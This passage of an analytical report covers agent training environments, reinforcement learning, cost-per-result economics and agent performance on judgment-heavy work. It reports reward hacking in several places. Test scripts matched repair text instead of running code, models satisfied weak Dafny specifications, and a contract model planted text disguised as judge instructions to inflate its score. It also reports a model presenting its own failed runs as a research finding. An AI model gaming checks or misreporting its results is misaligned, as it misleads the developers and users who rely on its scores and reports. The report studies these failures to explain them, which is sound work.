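Later work ran the tests. SWE-Gym, one of the first open sets of training environments for software agents, had 2,438 tasks. According to *SWE-TRACE*, R2E-Gym followed with more than 8,000 tasks and SWE-smith with 50,000, made from only 128 repositories by planting bugs in working code. *GLM-5* (2026) describes more than 10,000 tasks built from real issue reports in nine programming languages.

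Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the largest set of training environments so far in *SWE-Universe*. They work mostly at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. They started with 33.3 million pull requests and kept about a million that had tests and usually a linked problem report. An agent then tried to turn each one into a training environment by installing whatever the project needed and writing a script that failed on the buggy code and passed on the repaired code. If the script didn't do this, the agent tried again. On a separate set of pull requests, these retries raised the success rate from 82.6% to 94%.

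Some scripts passed this test by searching the source files for the text of the repair without running anything. A model trained with such a script would learn to write the expected text, so the researchers had a language model inspect every script and reject those that took this shortcut. Even Claude Opus 4.5, a strong agent, sometimes took it. Its scripts told the two versions apart in 85.0% of 320 test cases, but in only 77.8% when shortcuts didn't count.

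The result was 807,693 environments from 52,960 repositories. The researchers removed tasks that were too easy or too hard for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, then trained the model on remaining tasks with reinforcement learning. Its score on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has bug reports in several programming languages, rose from about 32% to 42.0%.

Many environments still have faults, such as ambiguous descriptions or tests that don't match the task. An agent built to find the faulty environments agreed with human labels only 78.7% of the time. When the tests are wrong, training rewards bad repairs or penalises good ones, and 800,000 scripts are too many for people to check by hand.

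By November 2026 the tasks had grown from single repairs to whole projects. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) describes 10,159 environments in which an agent must build a complete program from a written specification. The median original program has 26 source files and 4,200 lines of code. As a basic check on each environment, the original program must get full marks and an empty workspace must get none. Other attempts can score in between, so two imperfect attempts can get different scores.

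The researchers used the environments for imitation, not reinforcement learning. Qwen3.8-Max tried each task five times, and a much smaller model, with 35 billion parameters, learned from the 10,947 attempts that scored well enough. The smaller model's score on a benchmark of whole-project tasks rose from 23.8% to 46.4%. It gained between 1.3 and 6.8 points on four other benchmarks, three for bug repair and one for command-line work. Imitation avoids the problem of groups in which every attempt fails, because the larger model supplies the successes. Even Qwen3.8-Max got full marks in only 23% of attempts at the smallest fifth of the projects and 13% at the largest fifth.

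### Private data and formal proofs

Companies also want agents for work that is not on GitHub. Scale AI, which sells data and training services to such companies, published its own results in November 2025. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Performance with Reinforcement Learning via Verifiable Feedback Loops* (Chan, Kalmath and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that turns an insurance company's questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Each reward depended on whether the model's query returned the same result as an expert's.

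Training on only 506 expert-written examples raised accuracy from 18.8% to 40.6%, though the post's summary gives the final figure as 46.9%. By either figure, the trained model got more than half of the queries wrong. A far larger Qwen model without this training scored 21.9%. The trained model was not compared with the leading commercial models because the insurer's data had to stay on private machines.

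The team also had to make the check repeatable. Many queries used the current date, so the same query could return different results on different days. The team replaced the current date with a constant.

A second project trained models to answer questions about contracts, using about 4,000 questions and answers that lawyers had verified. The best model scored 83.6%, compared with 79.6% for GPT-5. When the contract didn't answer the question, the best model made something up 21% of the time, compared with 49% for GPT-5. In both training and the final evaluation, another model judged whether each answer matched the verified answer, so these figures are less certain than the SQL ones.

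Formal verification checks results much more strictly, but a strict check alone doesn't make training easy. For the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write programs in Dafny. A Dafny program comes with a formal specification of what it should do, and an automatic prover checks whether the program meets it.

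In the first experiment, the share of programs that passed rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. But many specifications were too weak, and the model had learned to satisfy them without solving the intended problem. Tan removed the faulty tasks and let the model see the prover's error messages and try again. On the remaining tasks, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%, which is probably closer to what the model could do.

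Verified programs are also scarce, so a model has seen few examples before reinforcement learning starts. A public bug report comes with tests written for another purpose, but somebody has to write a good specification for each Dafny task. Tan left the model unchanged and built software that split each Lean proof into parts and used the checker's messages to repair them. This raised the pass rate on a pilot set from 46.2% to 69.2%.

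### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training teaches a model anything new. *DeepSeekMath* reported that reinforcement learning made correct answers more common among a model's attempts but didn't increase the share of problems the model solved at least once.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after training. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model was ahead by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

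The original models probably weren't just guessing, even though a mathematics problem often has a short answer. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 grade-school problems that the original model rarely got right, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. Guessing is even less likely in programming, where a solution has to pass every test. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more probable and sometimes loses others, while imitating a stronger model did add new ways of reasoning. If so, the whole-project training with Qwen3.8-Max can add abilities through imitation, which has little to do with reinforcement learning.

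Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) defend the opposite view in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* They calculate a model's chance of solving a problem with *n* steps as *p*ⁿ, where *p* is its chance of getting each step right. If a model gets each step of a five-step problem right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. If training raises the accuracy per step to 70%, this rises to 17%. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem it almost never solved before.

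To test this, they invented four systems of algebra, so that models couldn't have seen the problems before. They trained models only on single operations, then tested the models on chains of two to five operations. Success on the chains closely followed the product of the accuracies on the individual steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Like Yue and colleagues, they found that some problems became harder for the model after training.

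The two sides disagree partly about what counts as an ability. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if the model finds no solution in 128 attempts. But a model with a 0.24% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 27% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. Yue and colleagues would say that the original model could already solve such a problem, though that ability isn't worth much to someone who pays for each attempt.

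On long tasks, the difference between making a model more reliable and giving it a new ability shrinks further. Raising accuracy per step from 95% to 99% increases the success rate on a 200-step task from about one in 28,500 to one in seven. Although this can be described as a gain in reliability, the original model would not have completed the task in any realistic number of retries.

Neither study settles the question for agents. Yue and colleagues tested single answers and thought that more training and repeated interaction with an environment might give different results. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on tasks in a suitable order can teach a model to do things it couldn't do at the start.

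### Rewards from rubrics and model judges

Most office work has no test suite, so developers also train models on scores from other models. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, recommends making tasks verifiable and scoring them with programs wherever possible, partly because developers know what they are rewarding when a program does the scoring.

*DeepSeek-R1* used a learned score for general helpfulness, produced by a reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of answers that another model had compared. It used this score only in the last 400 rounds of training, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. In that final stage, DeepSeek-R1's result on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instructions, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, and its result on ArenaHard rose from 75.6% to 92.3%.

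These gains are large, but the model that compared answers for training used ArenaHard's own instructions, so the training and the grading on that test may favor the same kinds of answers. Chen and colleagues warn about this kind of shared bias in their survey.

Scale's contract project shows how badly a judge can mislead training. The model learned to end its answer with a sentence stating that the question was unanswerable, set apart so that it looked like part of the judge's instructions. The judge then gave it a high score. When Chan and colleagues noticed this, they wrote a stricter prompt for the judge and graded the answers again:

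| Model | Original judge | Stricter judge |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model after 100 rounds | 71% | 56% |
| Trained model after 300 rounds | 90% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 64% |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 73% |

Between rounds 100 and 300, the model's score from the original judge rose by 19 points, while its score from a stricter judge fell by 24. The original judge was nearly as good as the stricter one at grading GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which had not been trained against it. A developer who tested the original judge only on other models' answers would therefore have had little reason to distrust it.

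Occasional false acceptances do the most damage on long tasks, even if the model doesn't seek them out. Suppose a judge accepts every right result and 1% of wrong ones, and the model gets each step right 95% of the time. On a 50-step task, 89% of the rewarded attempts are right. At 200 steps, real successes are so rare that only 0.35% of the rewarded attempts are right, and training would mostly reinforce attempts that the judge wrongly accepted.

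A more cautious approach is to have a program check the parts of open-ended work that it can. To train a model to make presentation slides, *GLM-5*'s developers had software draw the slides and inspect their layout. This can catch text that runs off the page, but not a weak argument. A developer could train the jeweller's agent never to promise more pieces than the workshop can make, since a program can compare the two numbers. The agent would still get no reward for finding customers who come back.

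## When can the cost of an agent's work be estimated in advance?

Anyone who uses an agent pays for its failed attempts as well as its successful ones. What a buyer needs to know is the cost per accepted result: all the money spent on attempts, checks and reviews, divided by the number of results that pass. If an attempt costs *a*, checking it costs *c*, the check never errs and the agent retries until it succeeds, the average is

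(*a* + *c*) / *q*

because the agent needs 1/*q* attempts on average. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, proposed the same ratio, without the checking cost, for comparing language models. It becomes infinite for a problem that a model never solves.

Suppose a bug-fixing agent costs $5 per attempt and succeeds half the time. If tests can check each repair for almost nothing, a successful repair costs $10 on average. If a person has to review each attempt, at $20 worth of time, the average rises to $50, of which $40 is for reviewing. Halving the agent's cost per attempt would then save only $5 per successful repair, while raising the success rate to 90% would save about $22.

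The person could also read only the repairs that pass the tests. If the tests accept all the correct repairs and 10% of the wrong ones, the person reads 55% of the attempts, and a correct repair costs $32.

If no one reads the repairs that pass the tests, the cost per accepted repair falls to $9.09. This is less than the $10 for perfect tests because the agent stops early whenever a wrong repair passes. But one accepted repair in 11 is wrong, and if each wrong one does $200 of damage, that adds about $18 to the average cost of an accepted repair. In this example, paying a person to read the passing repairs saves money only if a wrong one costs more than about $250, including the cost of redoing the repair.

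### Why the bill varies

With a 50% success rate, half of the repairs take one attempt, but one in eight takes more than three. The number of attempts follows a geometric distribution, whose standard deviation is

√(1 − *q*) / *q*

The standard deviation in this example is 1.4 attempts, so a repair checked by tests costs $10 on average, with a standard deviation of $7. If a person reviews every attempt, the average is $50 and the standard deviation is $35. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time needs 1.1 attempts on average, with a standard deviation of 0.35, while one that succeeds 10% of the time needs ten, with a standard deviation of 9.5.

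Over many tasks, cheap and expensive repairs offset each other. If a repair costs $10 on average, a hundred repairs have an expected cost of $1,000, with a standard deviation of only $71. This is why a company with many customers can charge a fixed price for each resolved support case.

All of this assumes that every task is equally hard for the agent. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on half of its tasks and 10% of the time on the rest. If it tries each task once, it completes half of them, which works out to two attempts per completed task. Retrying each failed task once raises completion only to 59%, and the average rises to 2.5 attempts per completed task, because nine in ten of the failed tasks are hard ones. Finishing every task would take an average of 5.6 attempts per task, even though the agent's average success rate on a first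 attempt is 50%.

Huang then used recorded runs of GPT-5 on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified to estimate what retrying would cost. With one attempt per task, the agent completed 59.7% of them at $0.70 per completed task. With up to four attempts, it completed 70.0% at $1.32. Each additional completion cost much more than that average, at $3.02 on the second attempt, $6.96 on the third and $10.14 on the fourth. A company that values a completed task at $5 should therefore stop after two attempts. Each attempt started afresh, so an agent that sees why its last attempt failed might do better.

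### Rereading the history

A forecast also needs *a*, the cost of one attempt, which depends heavily on the number of steps because the model rereads the whole history each time. If each of *n* steps adds *t* tokens, the model reads

*t* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

tokens in total. With 50 steps of 2,000 tokens, that is 2.55 million, although the history is only 100,000 tokens long at the end. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the reading. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found that agents repairing bugs used about 1,200 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat about code.

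There are several ways to reduce this. With caching, the provider keeps the results of processing earlier text and charges much less when the model reads it again. The software can also replace the history with a summary from time to time, or split the job into subtasks that each start with an empty history. The table compares these methods, assuming that cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, that a summary is 2,000 tokens long, and that a summary or a new subtask comes every ten steps:

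| Method | Cost of 50 steps, in full-price tokens | Cost of 100 steps, in full-price tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reread everything | 2.55 million | 10.1 million |
| Reread everything, with caching | 345,000 | 1.19 million |
| Summaries | 630,000 | 1.28 million |
| Separate subtasks | 550,000 | 1.1 million |

Caching gives a large discount, but the cost still grows faster than the number of steps. With summaries or subtasks, the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The figures leave out the cost of writing the summaries, and a summary may omit something the agent needs later. Subtasks work best when each has its own check, because later subtasks then don't need the full history of earlier ones.

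Even with caching, rereading can be the largest expense, as it was for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Bai and colleagues' data. In Smékal's *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), which used Kimi K3, the model's output made up only 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the cost. The split between rereading and output costs depends on each provider's prices, so a company that changes models may need a new forecast even if its tasks stay the same.

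### How much attempts vary

Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times on each task in SWE-bench Verified. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases the costs of runs on the same task differed by a factor of 30. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. The expensive runs repeatedly opened and edited the same files.

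Models also used more tokens on tasks that all eight failed than on tasks that all eight solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi K2. An estimate of *a* based only on successful runs will therefore be too low.

Human judgement of difficulty helps only a little in predicting token use. Of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task expected to take over an hour. The agents' own estimates were not much better. When Bai and colleagues let agents inspect the code before predicting their token use, the correlation with actual use was at most 0.39, and all the models guessed too low. Being good at a task doesn't seem to make a model good at predicting its usage. In *BAGEN* (2026), Claude Opus completed the most tasks on an information-search test, but the ranges it predicted for its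 usage contained the true figure only 23% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the weaker Claude Sonnet.

A trial run of a task predicts its cost better than the costs of other tasks do. Smékal ran Kimi K3 2,700 times on five bug repairs, varying the task description and how much the model reasoned. Predicting the cost of a new task from the other four gave a typical error of 161%. One trial run of the new task, which cost 11 cents, cut this error to 36%, and ten cut it to 25%. A budget based on one trial had to be 1.9 times the prediction to cover the true average cost in 90% of the settings.

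That result is useful for a job that a company will run many times, but less useful for a single bug, since the trial run may already have fixed it. The study also provides little evidence about forecasting *q*, because the model solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time.

Vague instructions made the work more expensive. Shortening a full description to a brief account of what the user wants raised the cost by about 30% on average, and by 115% on one task. Removing only the concrete examples of correct behaviour increased the number of turns by 7%, while removing a general statement of the success criteria had no measurable effect. These averages are rough because they come from only five tasks, but it makes sense that an agent finishes sooner when it can see exactly which cases have to work.

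### What a forecast needs

To estimate the cost per accepted result, a team needs a stable kind of task, a sample of past runs, an automatic count of the successes, and a limit on steps or spending. If 50 out of 100 past attempts succeeded, the true success rate is probably between 40% and 60%, so at $5 per attempt, each accepted result would cost about $8 to $12. With 10 successes in 20 attempts, the range widens to about $7 to $17. Collecting the sample can be inexpensive when tests score the results. According to *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), the median cost of running an agent on all of SWE-bench Verified was about $225 across 13 agents, or less than 50 cents a task.

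Limiting the spending on each attempt and the number of attempts guarantees a maximum cost. If an attempt may cost no more than $8 and each bug gets at most two attempts, working on 200 bugs can't cost more than $3,200, however badly the agent does.

A tight limit can stop runs that would have succeeded, though. Smékal repeated the 112 runs that had been stopped after 60 turns, this time with a limit of 120, and 108 succeeded. In *TestEvo-Bench* (2026), Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote satisfactory tests for 70.6% of tasks with a budget of $3 per task. Counting every run that cost more than $1 as a failure reduced this to 44.2%, but an agent that knew about the lower limit might have spent less.

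Past runs that hit a limit also make forecasting harder, because nobody knows how many more steps they would have taken. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) describes a method that uses such runs to set upper bounds on the steps a new task will need.

The cost of carrying out an instruction like "improve our marketing" is hard to estimate because no two such instructions are alike, which makes past runs a poor guide, and because no program can count the successes. The owner can still make the total spending predictable by setting a limit. The cost per accepted result remains unpredictable, because nobody knows how many acceptable results the agent will produce for that money.

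Data on everyday use also give the cost of a task without showing whether the agent did it well. Arena, a service that ranks models by how people use them, analysed more than 1.7 million agent sessions and publishes a cost per task for each model. To do this, it had to decide where one task ended and the next began. It counts only the first three tasks in a session, because later tasks carry the history of earlier ones and cost more. Judging quality adds to the cost. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that its benchmark of freelance projects still needs human judges and is becoming more expensive to score.

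### Measured costs

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) contains the broadest public comparison of agents' costs. It reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total, an average of $1.84 per run. On a test of using websites, one combination of model and harness cost $171 and another cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. The most expensive model offered the best accuracy for its price on only one benchmark.

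A general harness was cheaper than harnesses built for one benchmark in 20 of 24 comparisons, but the specialised ones were usually more accurate. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, they were more accurate in 11 of 12 comparisons. A narrow design can therefore raise the cost of each attempt and still be worthwhile because more attempts succeed.

These prices are from September 2025, and the team has since stopped adding new models. *ScienceIDE* (2026) gives more recent figures for agents tested on tasks built from scientific software. Anthropic's Fable succeeded on 67.1% of tasks at $7.90 each, and OpenAI's Astra on 63.1% at $3.56. Dividing cost by success rate gives $11.77 per success for Fable and $5.64 for Astra. But a laboratory that gets only one attempt at each task might care more about the cost of each additional success. On 100 tasks, Fable would solve four more than Astra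 and cost $434 more, or about $109 for each extra success. That could be a good price if a scientist would otherwise spend a working day on the task.

### Do longer tasks cost more per hour?

METR's time horizons don't account for cost, so part of their growth could come from spending more on each task. In December 2025, Ord examined this in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, using a METR chart of how each model's 50% time horizon rises with its budget per task. He divided the budget by the horizon to get a cost per hour of human work. At their most economical, the models ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer.

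Some models cost far more per hour near the limits of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising as horizons grow. He also suspects that the prices used for OpenAI's models were too high, because METR estimated them from an older model's prices.

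His method probably overstates the cost of a typical task. To reach a two-hour horizon, a model has to complete some tasks that are much longer than two hours. The budget has to be large enough for those tasks, but he divides it by only two hours. Based on METR's token counts, the estimated median cost of GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of one to two hours was $1.29. That figure leaves out failed attempts, so it understates the cost per accepted result, but it is far below $120 an hour.

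### When is a person cheaper?

A simple economic model combines an agent's hourly cost with a curve for how its success rate falls on longer tasks. Suppose the agent costs $15 for each hour of human work it replaces, a person costs $120 an hour, and reviewing an attempt takes a person a fifth as long as doing the task. The agent starts again from the beginning after each failure. The table gives the cost per accepted result for two time horizons and two of the curves that researchers have fitted to METR's data, a constant hazard rate and a Weibull curve with *k* at 0.6:

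| Horizon and curve | 8-hour task, tests only | 8-hour task, human review | 40-hour task, tests only | 40-hour task, human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours, constant hazard | $364 | $946 | $153,600 | $399,400 |
| 5 hours, *k* = 0.6 | $301 | $782 | $6,700 | $17,400 |
| 12 hours, constant hazard | $190 | $495 | $6,050 | $15,700 |
| 12 hours, *k* = 0.6 | $207 | $537 | $2,500 | $6,500 |
| A person does the task | $960 | $960 | $4,800 | $4,800 |

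For a day's work, the agent is cheaper than a person under every assumption, though only barely under one. For a week's work, it costs between half and 83 times as much as a person, depending on the assumption. Such a model is therefore unsuitable for budgeting tasks much longer than the ones an agent has been tested on.

The five-hour horizon, a common assumption in models of this kind in early 2026, is already out of date because Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours that February. Token prices go out of date just as fast. The time a person needs to review the work changes more slowly, so review will likely make up a growing share of the cost as models get cheaper.

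The half-life assumption behind the constant hazard rate is weaker still. It ignores tasks that an agent fails every time, so the model's average cost is too low. The assumption that the agent always restarts from the beginning has the opposite effect, making the estimate too high. If the 40-hour task splits into five 8-hour parts with good tests for each, the estimate in the most pessimistic row falls from $153,600 to about $1,800.

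### When an unpredictable agent is still worth using

A company doesn't have to let an agent retry until it succeeds. It can let the agent try once and give the task to a person if that fails. If the person costs *W* and the check is reliable, this saves money on average whenever

*a* + *c* < *qW*

If a task costs $120 when a person does it, a $5 attempt by an agent is worth making when the chance of success is above 4%, assuming the result can be tested for free. If checking the result adds $20 of human review, the chance has to be above 21%. When wages are high, even a fairly unreliable agent is therefore worth using, provided that its failures are easy to spot and do no harm.

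Falling prices reduce the threshold further. Erol and colleagues found that the cost of correctly answering a difficult mathematics problem halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025. The price of o3 fell by 80% after its release.

Cheaper tokens don't guarantee smaller bills, because newer agents may use more tokens and companies may run more agents. *Over half of businesses admit they're facing significantly higher AI costs* (Cawley, November 2026) reported that most businesses were spending significantly more than they had expected, even though token prices had fallen. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, April 2026) cited a report that Uber's engineers had already used up the company's AI budget for the year.

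Running several agents at once multiplies the cost. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, calculated that the output of one Astra agent costs about $6 an hour, which is easy to predict. But its testers often ran 20 to 50 agents in parallel, which at that rate would cost $120 to $300 an hour.

A predictable agent may cost more than an unpredictable one. Suppose one agent always succeeds and costs $100 per task, while another costs $5 per attempt, succeeds 20% of the time, and can retry until it passes a free, reliable test. The second agent costs $25 per task on average, with a standard deviation of $22. If the tasks are equally hard, it will cost more than $100 on only about one task in 87.

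## How much worse are agents at work that is hard to check?

No program can score work like the marketing order, so researchers who study it need people to judge each result. Their studies are therefore small, and each uses its own standard of good work. Studies from the second half of 2026 mostly found that agents do worse where judgment matters, but how much worse depends heavily on how the researchers scored the work.

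### Judgment at METR

METR measured its original time horizons on tasks that a program can score. On 20 November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published an update that added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than any in the original suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the main results, summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, as they had in METR's original chart, where the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. Models remained weaker at judgment than at coding.

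In one of the judgment tasks, models designed new tests for AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Yet METR also rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A design that clears the bar is probably useful, unless the bar is low. Even if it is low, models improved within a year at a task that has no automatic check.

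A horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, but that improvement from "clearly below" to "borderline above" has no unit, so nobody knows how many doublings it represents. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. METR's results are therefore good evidence that a gap exists, but not of how large it is.

METR had seen similar unevenness in Anthropic's strongest models. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most.

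METR tested Mythos 5.1 on both kinds of task. One task, Sunlight, asks an agent to do open-ended research and write a report, which someone has to read to judge. Another is a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible, whose results can be checked by timing them.

METR (2026) concluded in its November evaluation of Mythos 5.2 that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It based this mainly on the model's strong speedrun result and on what Anthropic had told it. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR had tested an early version of the model, and Anthropic had a chance to edit the summary before METR approved it.

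METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers the models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally early that year. Where progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They could rewrite existing programs, find security holes and make code faster. In the MirrorCode benchmark, agents have to recreate a complex program in another language without seeing its source code. They completed some tasks that would take people weeks. The original program gives the right output for any input, so an agent's version can be checked against it very reliably.

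The same agents were much weaker at strategic judgment, avoiding detection and anticipating an opponent. Some of this weakness may have little to do with how hard the work is to check. For example, AI companies have good reasons not to train their models to avoid detection.

### The work of a research institute

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, has tested models on its own employees' work. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a senior researcher at the institute, tried to hand over his tasks to AI, and it failed all of them. By October the institute had a larger collection of tasks, which included graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how six models did on these tasks by the standards for human employees. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on the rubrics.

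The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that involved judgment or learning a pattern from examples. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A program could have counted the missing answers, but a check on the numbers would not have caught Astra's misreading of them. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

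In November, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested those two models and four others. None of the six met the employee standard, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. The same month, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the new model had completed a formal, machine-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

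A score of 65% includes partial credit, so it isn't the share of tasks the models completed. Hong and colleagues say that the models' work on every one of these tasks would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. If a task has ten rubric items and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it meets all ten only 1.3% of the time (0.65¹⁰). To meet all ten half the time, it would need about a 93% chance on each. Real rubric items aren't independent, so the true figures will be different, but a model can improve a lot on such a rubric before anyone can stop checking its work.

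The test also leaves out tasks that models have mastered. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing such tasks, models will keep failing the ones that remain, even while doing more of Epoch's work. People don't always meet their employer's standard on a first draft either, so a fair comparison would also need scores for human drafts.

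### Freelance projects and professional assignments

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on 240 paid freelance projects from 23 fields. People judge whether an agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent in the paper met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

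This is the strongest evidence that agents can improve quickly at work that only people can judge. But the 41.3% score comes from the company that sells the model and is about twice the score of two other leading models, so it may not be typical of late 2026.

Part of the improvement may also come from fixing failures that are easy to detect. In the original test, 45.6% of the failures were work below professional standard, and another 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. A program can often detect that a file is missing or won't open. An agent could therefore have scored much higher on the index without getting any better at design or writing.

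Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, uses a harsher rule, under which one missing or faulty piece makes the whole assignment a failure. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026), the benchmark's 1,490 assignments come from more than 250 professionals in 55 industries and would each take a person hours to weeks. They include legal filings, financial models and designs for manufactured parts. In July, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, had the best score, at 26.2%.

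On the hardest assignments, which are long and involve many steps, Codex succeeded on 8.6% and the average for all systems was 2.6%. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 failed all of these assignments. One configuration used $630 worth of computing and 763 million tokens but succeeded only 2.9% of the time.

Newer models have since replaced these, and a lack of checks doesn't fully explain the low scores. Some of the assignments must be fairly easy to verify, since a machine part either fits or doesn't. The hardest ones are unusually long, which would make them hard for an agent even if a program could score them all.

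These three studies can't be ranked by difficulty because their scoring rules differ. A model that gets nine parts of an assignment right and one wrong would score 90% on a rubric like Epoch's and zero in the Berkeley study. Its result on the Remote Labor Index would depend on whether the professional had also made mistakes.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published figures on how agents do at tasks its own researchers give them. In the first of two reports, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue.

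The second report, with the same main title, followed on 18 November. In it, OpenAI estimated how often agents completed research tasks without human help. The percentages in the table appear in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last two columns convert them into 50% time horizons using the curve from Hilton's model, *q* = *h* / (*h* + *t*), with *t* at the geometric middle of each band:

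| Estimated human time | Completed in March | Completed in October | Implied horizon in March | Implied horizon in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 51 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 51 minutes | 3.0 hours |

Both bands imply the same horizon in March, which gives some support for using the curve. From March to October, the implied horizon doubled every four to five months, nearly as fast as in METR's original chart. But it is much shorter than the horizon on METR's tasks, which was already about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February.

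OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. These figures understate the improvement if researchers gave better agents harder work, and overstate it if researchers learned which jobs to keep for themselves.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the difference in level discredits forecasts built on METR's chart. He puts the internal horizon at 80% success at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's data for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

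In those ratios, Naam's long horizons are converted from scores on Epoch's index rather than measured, because METR hasn't measured all of these models. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. For example, an agent on Hilton's curve with a 50% horizon of three hours has an 80% horizon of 45 minutes. If 15% of the requests are impossible, perhaps because the agent lacks access to a file or the researcher has asked for something that can't work, the agent has to succeed at 94% of the possible requests to succeed 80% of the time overall. Its 80% horizon then drops to 11 minutes, while its 50% horizon drops only to 2.1 hours.

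Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections he has received. Such tasks might explain much of the factor of 33, but nobody can say how much without knowing how common they are. A company that wants to hand over work and not look at it again has to accept these failures, whatever causes them.

OpenAI's success rates also varied by type of task, but not in line with how easy the results are to check. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. That code should be fairly easy to check, since engineers can test its output and time it, but writing it may be harder than monitoring a training run.

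Agents can be useful even when their success rates are low. In response to a hypothetical survey question, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. This makes sense if the researchers can usually tell when an agent has failed.

### Doing research and judging it

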